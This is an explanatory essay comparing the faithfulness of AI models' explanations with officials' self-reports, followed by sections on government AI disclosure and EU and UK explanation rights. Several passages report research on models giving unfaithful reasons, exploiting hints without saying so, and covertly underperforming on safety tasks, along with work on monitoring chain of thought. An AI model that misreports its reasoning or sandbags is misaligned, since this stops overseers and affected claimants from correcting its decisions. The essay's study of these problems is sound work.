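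Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, sometimes to dismiss them as irrelevant to a loan. As a result, fewer of the influences on its answers counted as unmentioned, but a model can write that it is ignoring a fact and still be affected by it.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In all these tests, researchers infer what drove an answer by changing the input. Anthropic's researchers instead traced the computation itself when Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59, and compared it with the model's account (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025).

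At school, people learn to add the 6 and the 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The answer is 95. The model got there by working along two routes at once:

- One route estimated the size of the answer. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrived at something near 92.
- The other route worked out only the last digit. The model had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

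Near 92 and ending in 5, the best fit is 95. At no point did the researchers find the model carrying a 1.

When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. That explanation justifies the answer, because anybody can follow the steps and confirm that it is 95, but it is wrong about what the model did. Both methods use the last digits, but the explanation leaves out the estimate the model made and includes a carrying step it didn't perform.

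The difference matters mainly when the sum is wrong. If the model had answered 85, a reader of its explanation would look for a mistake in the carrying, when the fault lay in the estimate. Similarly, a claimant who receives a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a refusal may correct the wrong thing.

Models other than Claude have also developed their own ways of doing arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and found that these models represent numbers along a spiral. They propose that the models add by rotating positions on the spiral, much as people add hours on a clock. On a dial numbered 0 to 9, moving the hand 6 steps from 0 and then 9 more leaves it at 5, the last digit of 15.

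A model's written reasoning can match its computation, though. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the square root of 0.64 and found internal activity representing the square root of 64, an intermediate step the model had also written down. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, its written reasoning described a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When given a suggested answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to that answer. A model that reads "probably not eligible" at the top of a file might similarly work backwards from that conclusion when it assesses the evidence below.

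### Why explanations and causes come apart

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do addition without such examples, so its explanations may not match how it adds. Similarly, the decision letters in a model's training text cite the official criteria, whatever their writers were really thinking, so a model that imitates them will cite the criteria even if something else drove its decision.

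Later training can widen the gap. Developers often reward a model for reaching the right answer, without directly rewarding it for giving accurate reasons. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Young describes, rewards led models to exploit hints more often, but the models mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. Rewarding good reasons may not solve the problem, because the people or programs that score an explanation can usually judge only whether it is convincing. Chua and Evans found some evidence that training with reward models makes responses less faithful.

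A model can also underperform without disclosing it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done so on some tasks.

People also give sincere reasons that don't match what caused their decisions. But the mismatch in a model may not be permanent, because developers can train its explanations directly.

### Teaching models to report on themselves

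In this research, introspection means that a model reports facts about its own workings instead of guessing them from what people usually write. Researchers hope that a model has some access to its own computations that an outside observer lacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that once a model can do this, anyone can ask it a follow-up question in an ordinary chat. A claimant could question such a model without hiring a specialist.

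*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models often can't explain themselves without special training, but can learn to. After the training, a model explained its own computations more accurately than other models trained to explain the same computations. This may be because the model has access to its own internal workings, or only because it is the closest match to itself, since explanations improved the more the explaining model resembled the one it was explaining. A claimant would care more about whether the explanation was accurate than about which of these made it so.

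Some self-knowledge may also develop without training for it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-8B, that was trained to begin its responses to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. The model also learned to predict what its first word would be for a given question, though it had never practised doing so. However, it had only 50 possible words to choose from, and knowing how a response will begin is far from knowing why a claim failed.

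According to the survey, researchers have since trained models to report their reasoning, tendencies and objectives, and how further training has changed them. Training a model to make these reports changes it, so an explanation may describe the earlier version more accurately than the version giving the explanation. Reports about objectives are harder to check than a prediction about a first word.

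A council could partly solve the checking problem by training and testing a model on influences the council had already measured. For instance, it could change the tone of many claimants' letters, record when this altered the decision, and test whether the model's account was correct on new files. Success would be good evidence that the model reports the influence of tone correctly, but it might still be wrong about influences nobody had measured.

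Another option is to look for mismatches between the model's written reasoning and its internal activity. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) presents a detector that translates internal activity into words and tracks how it develops as the model reasons. It outperformed existing methods on two sets of test cases. The paper recommends treating the detector's output as a diagnostic aid and not as the true explanation, so it might help an auditor choose which decisions to examine but couldn't settle an appeal.

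### When written reasoning is informative

Written reasoning is more likely to reveal what a model is doing when the model can't do the task without it. A person can guess whether 36 + 59 is close to 100 without writing anything, but would struggle to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head. Their written work on the multiplication therefore has to include steps they used. Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's chain of thought may likewise be more faithful on demanding tasks than in résumé screening, where a model can easily produce plausible reasons for a decision it would have made anyway.

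Researchers can test this dependence by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer with half its reasoning missing, it probably didn't need that half. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues ran such tests on Claude models in 2023 and found that the influence of the reasoning varied considerably from task to task.

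*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) used similar interventions in many languages. The models' written reasoning was more faithful in languages with less available text, meaning that their answers depended more on it. A likely explanation is that the models know less in those languages and have to work more out in writing. The languages and tasks that produced more faithful reasoning were moderately consistent across the four models.

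For public decisions, this implies that a model's written reasoning may be more trustworthy when the model must reconcile dates and symptoms across a 300-page medical file than when it decides a simple claim from a one-page summary. But fewer tasks may require written reasoning as models like Claude Mythos 5.2 get better at working without it. The reasoning could also include every date the model needed and still omit that the claimant's accent, as it appeared in a transcript, had counted against the claimant.

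Hint tests may understate how informative a model's reasoning is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any readable explanation leaves things out, and a hint might only lead a model to reconsider the question and find a good argument, which it then relies on. An explanation that gave the argument but not the hint would be incomplete but not made up. This defence is weaker for the two loan applications, because the model drew opposite conclusions from the same finances.

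Incomplete reasoning can still expose a problem when there are many cases to search. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be very useful for monitoring a model even if it doesn't perfectly match the computation. If a colleague's note had swayed 1,000 decisions and its influence appeared in the reasoning for only 25% of them, an auditor searching the records would still find about 250 cases. The hiring results are more worrying because the influence of the names never appeared in the reasoning, so an auditor could have found it only by changing the names and running the résumés again.

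Reasons also give the claimant something to check, even if they aren't what drove the decision. Suppose a council tells a claimant that it refused a hardship grant because the household has £4,000 in savings, when it has only £400. The claimant can send a bank statement and win the appeal without knowing anything about the model's internal activity. The council can then run the file again with the correct figure. If the model still refuses the claim but gives a different reason, the savings probably didn't decide the first refusal.

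## How well officials explain their own decisions

Officials can usually say why they decided a case, but even an honest answer may be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Almost four times as many people chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

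In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". The pair "ocean–moon" was meant to make them think of Tide. Across eight such pairs, learning the pair doubled the share of students giving the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. That may have been true, but it doesn't explain why learning the pair made them more likely to think of Tide.

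A third experiment is closer to what happens in a benefits office. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. The teacher's appearance and accent were the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold version found these traits irritating. They believed the traits had made them dislike the teacher, when the dislike had come first. Similarly, a disability assessor who comes to dislike a claimant could start to hear the claimant's answers as evasive, and then sincerely give that as the reason for refusing the claim.

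Nisbett and Wilson think people explain themselves by judging which causes seem plausible, rather than by observing what happened in their minds. In one of their tests, 152 students read an extract from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports about themselves were no more accurate than outsiders' guesses. Similarly, a language model might explain a refusal by giving the reasons that usually accompany one.

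On this theory, people will explain their decisions correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An official who refuses a claim because a form is missing will probably say so. An official who read the medical evidence differently because of the claimant's accent is much less likely to know it.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, as rental homes do. The researchers worked out from the choices how each person had made them, and compared this with the person's own account. People often knew how they had chosen, and described it more accurately than informed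 observers did. Deciding a benefit claim is more like these choices than like choosing between identical stockings, because it involves weighing several known facts. Officials may therefore have a fair idea of how much weight they gave to each piece of evidence.

The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment tested whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. This distinction may mean that the experiment doesn't discredit introspection, but it doesn't help a refused claimant, who wants to know what caused the decision.

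### Giving reasons for a choice they didn't make

Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, so they could rarely show that a particular person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

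Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they mentioned afterwards. They gave reasons for the swapped photographs as confidently and in as much detail as for their real choices. Some cited features that only the rejected woman had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

People also miss swaps in things they can taste and in opinions they might be expected to defend. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), shoppers detected no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people rated moral statements on a form that used a hidden slip of paper to reverse two of them. One version of the form asked whether governments should be able to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants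 accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

More recent work suggests that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues asked 41 people to choose between photographs, and a computer swapped 8 of their 30 choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps immediately, and the total rose to 92% after the researchers explained the trick. Their pupils had widened at swapped pictures even when they said nothing. The result was weaker for faces, which the original experiment had used. A second group of 23 people, who chose between faces, reported 72% of swaps at some point and could later identify only 20 of the 68 they had let pass.

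*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found that people report more mismatches when the experimenter seems unreliable, so some people may notice a mismatch but stay silent out of deference. Deference can't explain every unreported mismatch, because Vogel found in a thesis that people still miss false feedback when told to look for it.

The criticism weakens the claim that people don't know what they chose, but it offers claimants little reassurance. Ten of Grassi's participants never reported a swap while explaining their choices, and eight of them said they had given reasons for the wrong picture anyway. Most of the ten had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. A caseworker who has to write a refusal letter after a manager overrules them is in a similar position.

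Skilled questioning can help people examine their own choices. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the card trick in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), but had an expert guide some participants through describing their choice. Those participants detected the swap 80% of the time. However, it is easier for a person to remember which photograph they chose than to know what made it attractive.

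### Do officials do better?

Officials have advantages that these participants lacked. They work from written criteria, can reread the file, and often record their reasons as they go. A caseworker is unlikely to mistake a refusal for an award, so the detection rates from choice-blindness experiments are a poor guide to benefit decisions. Officials are more likely to share the other weakness, not knowing what influenced them, because they can know the rules without knowing how their impression of the claimant affected their reading of the evidence.

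Zerilli and colleagues cite a 2018 review of studies on prejudicial publicity, such as news reports that make a defendant look guilty. The review concluded that such publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, although the great majority of both try hard to be impartial. This is some evidence that judges don't know how much the publicity influences them, since they could presumably correct for it if they did.

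Officials can also come up with reasons after they decide. Zerilli and colleagues describe it as well known that judges sometimes settle on a fair outcome, find no precedent for it, and search until some justification turns up. The judgment may be legally sound, but it won't faithfully explain how the judge reached the outcome. None of this shows how often the reasons in judgments or decision letters differ from the real ones. To measure that, researchers would need to test officials' explanations much as they have tested models'.

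### What institutions add

Public institutions don't rely on officials' self-knowledge. Someone who is refused Personal Independence Payment gets a letter with reasons, can ask the department to reconsider, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. Other safeguards apply to officials more widely, although the details differ between countries and types of decision:

| Safeguard | What it can provide | What it can miss |
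| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to give reasons | A statement that the claimant can dispute | Whether those reasons produced the decision |
| Files and notes | The evidence, and what the official wrote at the time | Anything the official left out |
| Questioning | Contradictions and admissions | Influences the official doesn't know about |
| Appeal | A corrected decision | Why the original decision went wrong |
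| Freedom of information | Guidance, statistics and correspondence | Anything nobody recorded |
| Discipline or removal from office | A person who answers for the decision | The cause of the decision, unless an investigation finds it |

A benefits tribunal doesn't have to find out the caseworker's actual reasons for refusing a claim. It can look at the evidence about the claimant's kitchen, choose the descriptors itself, and award the benefit. Most claimants would be happy with that. But if the caseworker had refused the claim because of the claimant's accent, the tribunal could correct the decision without discovering the prejudice. The caseworker could then refuse another claimant for the same reason, and that claimant might not appeal.

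Appeals can also be weakest when a decision depends on a judge's personal impressions. Zerilli and colleagues point out that higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, because the judge saw the witness in person. Higher courts are similarly reluctant to overturn discretionary decisions, and many appeals need the court's permission. So a judge who disbelieved a witness because of their manner may never have to defend that impression in detail.

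Involving more people helps only if they examine the reasons properly. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if the stranger gave a reason, even one as empty as needing to make copies. They acknowledge that a public committee differs from an office queue. But a committee that asks for reasons could still accept bad ones.

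Having to give reasons can improve a decision even if the reasons don't faithfully explain it. A caseworker who intends to refuse a claim but has to choose a descriptor for cooking may realise that the evidence supports 4 points instead of 2. Records also let people compare many cases. A high refusal rate among people from one area, for example, could reveal a problem that isn't visible in any single letter.

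Officials and ministers can also lose their jobs. Zerilli and colleagues argue that such penalties exist because human motives lead people to act badly, and that a machine without those motives doesn't need the penalties. This overlooks that penalties also give somebody a reason to find and fix mistakes. A government that fully delegates benefit decisions to a model could keep some of that incentive by making a named official responsible for the results.

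These institutions generally give the claimant a justification to contest and a person who must answer for it. They sometimes expose the real cause of a decision, especially when an official wrote it down, but most can do their work without finding it.

### Should algorithms have to meet a higher standard?

In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords said that no AI system should make decisions with a substantial effect on somebody's life unless it could fully and satisfactorily explain them. Few officials could meet that standard if it required them to reveal how their minds had worked. Zerilli and colleagues object to this double standard, and their argument has four main premises:

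1. An official's reasons don't reveal the mental process behind a decision.
2. Such reasons are nevertheless good enough for public decisions, including those of judges.
3. AI systems can give reasons of a similar kind, such as which facts counted most or what would have changed the result.
4. The transparency a decision needs depends on what is at stake, not on who or what makes it.

They conclude that AI should not generally have to reveal more of its inner workings than people do. They would probably accept a stricter standard if AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulators would then have reason to get the best out of it.

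This argument works well, at least for the letter refusing the benefit claim. "If you had needed supervision to cook, you would have scored 8 points and qualified" is a useful reason whether a caseworker or a model gives it. It would be odd to require the model's letter to include a diagram of its internal activity. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise argue that there are better ways to make decisions fair and open to challenge than exposing an algorithm's inner workings.

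The second premise is weaker. People may accept an official's reasons because they can appeal if the reasons are bad, or because they overestimate how well they understand other people. Neither is a good argument for accepting the same kind of reasons from a machine whose decisions can't be appealed. The third premise also needs qualifying, because the reasons a model gives can be false.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for algorithms. Their main argument can be set out in the same way:

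1. Important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost.
2. Some decisions can't be properly explained without technical details of how the system works.
3. It is more often feasible to get those details for an algorithm than for a human brain.
4. People design algorithms, so they bear more responsibility for how algorithms work than for how other people think.

They conclude that a higher standard should be the default for algorithms, although other considerations can outweigh it. Their example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. An automatic system pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor gave it a false reading. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing would explain this but leave out the design flaw, the system's heavy reliance on one sensor.

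A benefits office could have a similar fault. Suppose its scanning software drops the second page of every doctor's letter, and the model refuses a claim because it finds no evidence that the claimant needs supervision. The stated reason would be the model's actual reason, but the office would also need to know about the missing pages. A post room that lost pages would mislead a caseworker in the same way, so the example is a better argument for investigating the whole process, whoever makes the decision, than for holding algorithms to a special standard.

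The point about feasibility is stronger. Investigators can examine a model in ways that they can't examine a caseworker, and Günther and Kasirzadeh note that people may also have a right to privacy against such intrusion. Few people would want caseworkers to undergo brain scans to check the reasons given in their decision letters, even if the scans worked.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some algorithms have no reasons that people could recognise. A network that identifies dogs in pictures might rely on a combination of pixel colours that matches no human concept. Both sides of the debate draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that explaining something by its beliefs and aims works only if the explanation helps predict what it will do. By that test, "we refused because you can cook with an aid" explains a model's decision only if the model generally refuses other claimants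 who can cook with an aid. A council could check this on other files. Some caseworkers' explanations would presumably fail the same test.

It makes sense to hold letters from officials and models to the same standard, but to test models more thoroughly because that is possible. Algorithms can be more transparent than people in one way, which is that a decision can be repeated with one fact changed. Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people.

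### Running 1,000 files again

Suppose a council uses a language model to decide claims for a hardship grant, and nationality is irrelevant under the rules. The council has the model decide 1,000 files from British claimants. It then changes "British" to "Portuguese" in each file, leaves everything else the same, and runs the files again.

| | Granted as Portuguese | Refused as Portuguese |
| --- | --- | --- |
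| **Granted as British** | 560 | 50 |
| **Refused as British** | 10 | 380 |

The model granted 610 claims in the first run and 570 in the second. The net fall was 4 percentage points, but 60 decisions changed, 50 against the claimant and 10 in the claimant's favour.

The council runs the original British files a second time to see how many decisions flip by chance, and 20 do, 10 in each direction. The 10 flips in favour of Portuguese claimants are therefore no more than chance would produce, but the 50 against them are far more.

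If nationality made no difference, each of the 60 flips would be equally likely to go either way. The council would expect about 30 against the claimant, with a standard deviation of √60 / 2, or about 3.9. Fifty is more than five standard deviations above 30, and the probability of a result that lopsided is less than one in a million.

The nationality line influenced the model's decisions on these files. The council can be confident of this because it changed nothing else, and it doesn't need to understand the model's internal activity or trust its explanations. It can also estimate that about 40 claimants lost the grant because the nationality was changed, although this doesn't show which ones.

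The council could try something similar with its caseworkers, but it can't make a caseworker forget a file and decide it afresh. Instead, it could randomly label 500 files British and 500 Portuguese and share them among the staff. Suppose the caseworkers had exactly the same bias as the model and granted 61% of the British files and 57% of the Portuguese ones. The uncertainty in that gap would be:

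standard error = √(0.61 × 0.39 / 500 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 500) ≈ 0.031

The gap of 4 points is only about 1.3 times the standard error of 3.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The council would need roughly 1,200 files in each group for the same gap to reach twice the standard error. Even then, the result would apply to the office as a whole, not to any particular caseworker, and staff might be unusually careful if they suspected a test.

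The test of the model doesn't show why nationality mattered. The model might have learned a prejudice from its training text, or it might have wrongly treated Portuguese claimants as needing an extra document. The council would need a different remedy for each problem. To tell them apart, it would have to run further tests, for example by adding a sentence confirming that the claimant has supplied every document.

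Finding no extra flips would not show that the model is unbiased either. The files would still contain British claimants' names, birthplaces and letters, and the model might respond to those instead of the nationality line. Changing all of them together would make the test more realistic, but the council would then know less about which one affected the decisions.

The result also doesn't guarantee anything about new cases. In Günther and Kasirzadeh's example of dog pictures, changing the colour of one pixel might alter the answer for one picture but not for another. Nationality might likewise matter only when the medical evidence is weak, so a council whose 1,000 files mostly had strong evidence would underestimate the problem. If the supplier updates the model, the council would have to run the files again, because the old results describe a system it no longer uses.

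## What governments disclose about the systems they use

The council in that example ran the model itself, so it could rerun the 1,000 files as often as it liked. A claimant, a journalist or a company that lost a tender could do the same only if the council allowed it or a court ordered it. So a system that experts could in principle examine may stay closed to everyone outside the office that uses it. Albania is the best-known example. Its government promised complete transparency from an AI "minister" but has disclosed very little about how the system works.

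### Albania's AI minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, Albania's portal for government services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of the cabinet and promised that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible, and every public fund 100% transparent", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Ending corruption in tenders would not by itself make public funds transparent, or vice versa.

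The president's decree on the new cabinet didn't list Diella, but it made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so there is at least a named politician to hold accountable if something goes wrong. A month after the announcement, DW found that the government had given no details about Diella's training data, code or human supervision. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called Diella "just a chatbot". *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that in February 2026 Semanaj still knew of no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

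The investigative outlet Slow Media Albania learned a little more by questioning Rama's office, and the outlet's founder described the replies in the magazine Transitions. The office wrote that Diella makes no administrative or legal decisions on its own, that whoever uses it remains responsible, and that its models run on Microsoft's cloud service. AKSHI limits what it discloses about the technology, citing national security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Those concerns justify secrecy about how the portal protects citizens' records, but they wouldn't justify hiding how much a tender score depends on price, since knowing that wouldn't help anyone break into a database.

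By December 2025 the plans for tenders were more specific. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), a summary by a Canadian law firm, lists four jobs for Diella: helping to draft the description of what the government wants to buy, specifying who may bid, setting price limits, and checking that bidders' documents are complete and valid. A procurement expert would review its recommendations at each stage, so the work would not be fully delegated to the system. The system would also keep an audit trail, a record that people could use to trace how a decision was made.

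Such a record could still leave out the corrupt part of a tender. Suppose a ministry wants 500 laptops, and an official instructs Diella to require a security certificate that only one local firm holds. Diella drafts the terms correctly, checks every document and finds a single valid bid. The audit trail would show who asked for the certificate and when, but not that the official's cousin owns the firm. Someone outside the ministry could work this out by looking up the firm's owners, but only if they could read the trail.

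### The investigation of the agency behind it

In December 2025 a special court ordered measures against eight people, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and its deputy director went under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect the two of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders. They allege that the group threatened competitors into withdrawing their appeals, and that some businessmen only pretended to compete.

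Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The case is therefore not evidence that anyone corrupted Diella. But it weakens the promise that Diella would clean up tenders, because the people who run a system can influence what it records and who sees the records. Even an algorithm that scored every bid perfectly would not have detected the alleged threats, because the record would have shown only that a competitor had dropped an appeal.

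Reports differ on the legal position of the accused. In January 2026, the Kosovan newspaper Koha wrote that the director and deputy had not yet been formally charged. In August, IntelliNews reported that both had been charged, along with two owners of technology companies, but that none had been indicted. Later that month, Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reported the arrest of Ergys Agasi, a businessman whom prosecutors accuse of helping to lead the scheme.

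The latest report on Karçanaj, Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026), dates from 17 November. It describes Karçanaj as the agency's former director, still under investigation on accusations of violating the equality of bidders in tenders as part of a structured criminal group. The High Court had replaced house arrest with a duty to report to the judicial police twice a month. Karçanaj may not leave the country, and the authorities hold the passport. None of these reports mentions a conviction.

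### The plan of November 2026

On the day of that report, Rama presented a new model for centralised public procurement (Vizion Plus, *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). The government's summary, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (Media and Information Agency), describes technology that supports every step while people still make the decisions. Rama promised businesses "absolute transparency". Diella would collect a bidder's paperwork from more than 40 public registers, and procurement notices would follow the European Union's standard electronic forms. According to Kokonozi's report for the public broadcaster RTSH, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026), a second virtual assistant called Gjoni is to join Diella.

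Rama also announced that Diella would supervise technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. This seems to conflict with the earlier plan, in which human experts reviewed Diella's recommendations. Perhaps Diella and the experts are meant to check each other. If so, a losing bidder would want to know whose view prevails when they disagree. No bidder is in that position yet, since Rama described the country as ready to start building the new electronic system.

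The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but IntelliNews noted in August that the government had not yet fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. "Auditable" could mean that anybody can read the records, that losing bidders can read their own, or that only a state auditor can read them. A state auditor might catch a dishonest official, but giving only the auditor access would fall far short of absolute transparency.

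Some of the better evidence in Rama's speech had nothing to do with AI. Tenders negotiated without prior notice fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. Only 23% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU in 2025. Outsiders can check figures like these if governments publish their procurement notices. But if prosecutors are right that some companies only pretended to compete for AKSHI contracts, a tender with one real bidder and one sham bidder would have counted as competitive.

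### Public registers

AKSHI, Albania's government IT agency, told Slow Media Albania that it doesn't track which institutions use AI or biometric cameras. Public registers, which are websites that list and describe the algorithms a government uses, are meant to fill such gaps. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020. The UK introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024.

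A British record has two levels, much like the arrangement BritainThinks' participants favoured. The first briefly describes what the tool does and why the office uses it. The second covers the supplier, the data, the tool's part in the decision, the human oversight and the risks. The standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact directly with the public.

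Departments were slow to comply. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that the register held nine records, while an independent count had found at least 55 automated tools in use by public authorities. By January 2025 there were 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The register has grown since, but without an official total of tools in use, its length doesn't show how complete it is. The duty to publish comes from government policy, not statute, and departments can withhold information for reasons such as national security.

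The Guardian's report was about a tool that the Department for Work and Pensions used to choose which claims for Universal Credit advances to investigate for fraud. Universal Credit is the main British working-age benefit. The department's own analysis had found that the tool picked out people from some groups more often than others without good reason. This came to light through a freedom of information request by the charity Public Law Project. People might have learned from a register entry that the tool existed, but they probably wouldn't have learned about the disparity unless the department had chosen to include it.

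Even a full record can say little about how much a person contributes to the decisions. Suppose two procurement offices both state that an expert reviews every AI recommendation, and in both of them the experts accept 990 out of 1,000:

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones the experts reject | Wrong ones they accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First office | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Second office | 60 | 10 | 50 |

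Suppose experts in two government offices each accept 99% of an AI model's recommendations. In the first office, the experts are careful and the model is good. In the second, the experts miss five out of six of the model's mistakes. The two offices could have identical register entries, and publishing their acceptance rates wouldn't show the difference. Somebody would have to re-examine a random sample of the accepted recommendations, or insert some that are known to be wrong and check whether the experts catch them.

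### Legal rights to an explanation

A register describes a system in general, but a claimant who has been refused wants to know about that decision. European law gives people some rights to information about individual decisions, in addition to officials' ordinary duty to give reasons.

The main EU rules on automated decisions come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly serious way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally rely on such a law. Under Article 15, a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

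The word "solely" could let an office avoid Article 22 by having a person approve each result. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply when a caseworker nearly always follows a model's recommendation. That would depend on how much the recommendation influenced the decision in practice, which a claimant would find hard to prove without the office's records.

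In February 2025 the same court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated credit check, had rated the customer as not creditworthy enough. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

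So the court asked for an explanation and did not accept access alone as a substitute. "Actually applied" also suggests that a merely plausible justification isn't enough. That could be a problem for an office that relies only on a language model's explanations of its own decisions, because such explanations often leave out something that influenced the decision. Running the file again with one fact changed would be a safer basis for the kind of explanation the court wanted.

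Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, even if a person made the decision. The decision must have significantly affected them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be based on output from a "high-risk" system in one of the areas the Act lists, which include eligibility for public benefits, hiring, and much of policing and migration control.

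| Provision | What it covers | What a person can get | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Serious decisions made solely by automated means | Protection from such decisions, with exceptions that require safeguards | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The same decisions | Meaningful information about the logic and consequences | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Serious decisions based on output from listed high-risk systems, even if a person decides | An explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements | Start date of 2 August 2026, but its reach depends on the timetable for high-risk rules |

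In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could affect the last entry. It would postpone the Act's central rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for areas such as benefits. The proposal would not change the start date of Article 86, but it would delay the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. If those rules are postponed, a claimant who invokes Article 86 now could face the objection that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

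The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes fully automated decisions easier to justify, as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records, so they should still protect somebody claiming Personal Independence Payment. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to British public bodies deciding British claims.

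None of this would help a company much if it lost an Albanian tender. Albania is outside the EU, although in 2024 it adopted a data protection law modelled on the GDPR. The GDPR protects people, not companies, and public procurement isn't among the high-risk areas in the AI Act. (The Act is narrower than DW's claim that a human must review and sign off every algorithm that influences public administration in the EU.) The bidder would have to rely on procurement law, which in the EU entitles losing bidders to be told why they were rejected and what advantages the winning bid had. As for ordinary Albanians, Transitions reports that formal checks on the privacy risks of such systems become compulsory only in 2027.

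### Trade secrets and the fear of gaming

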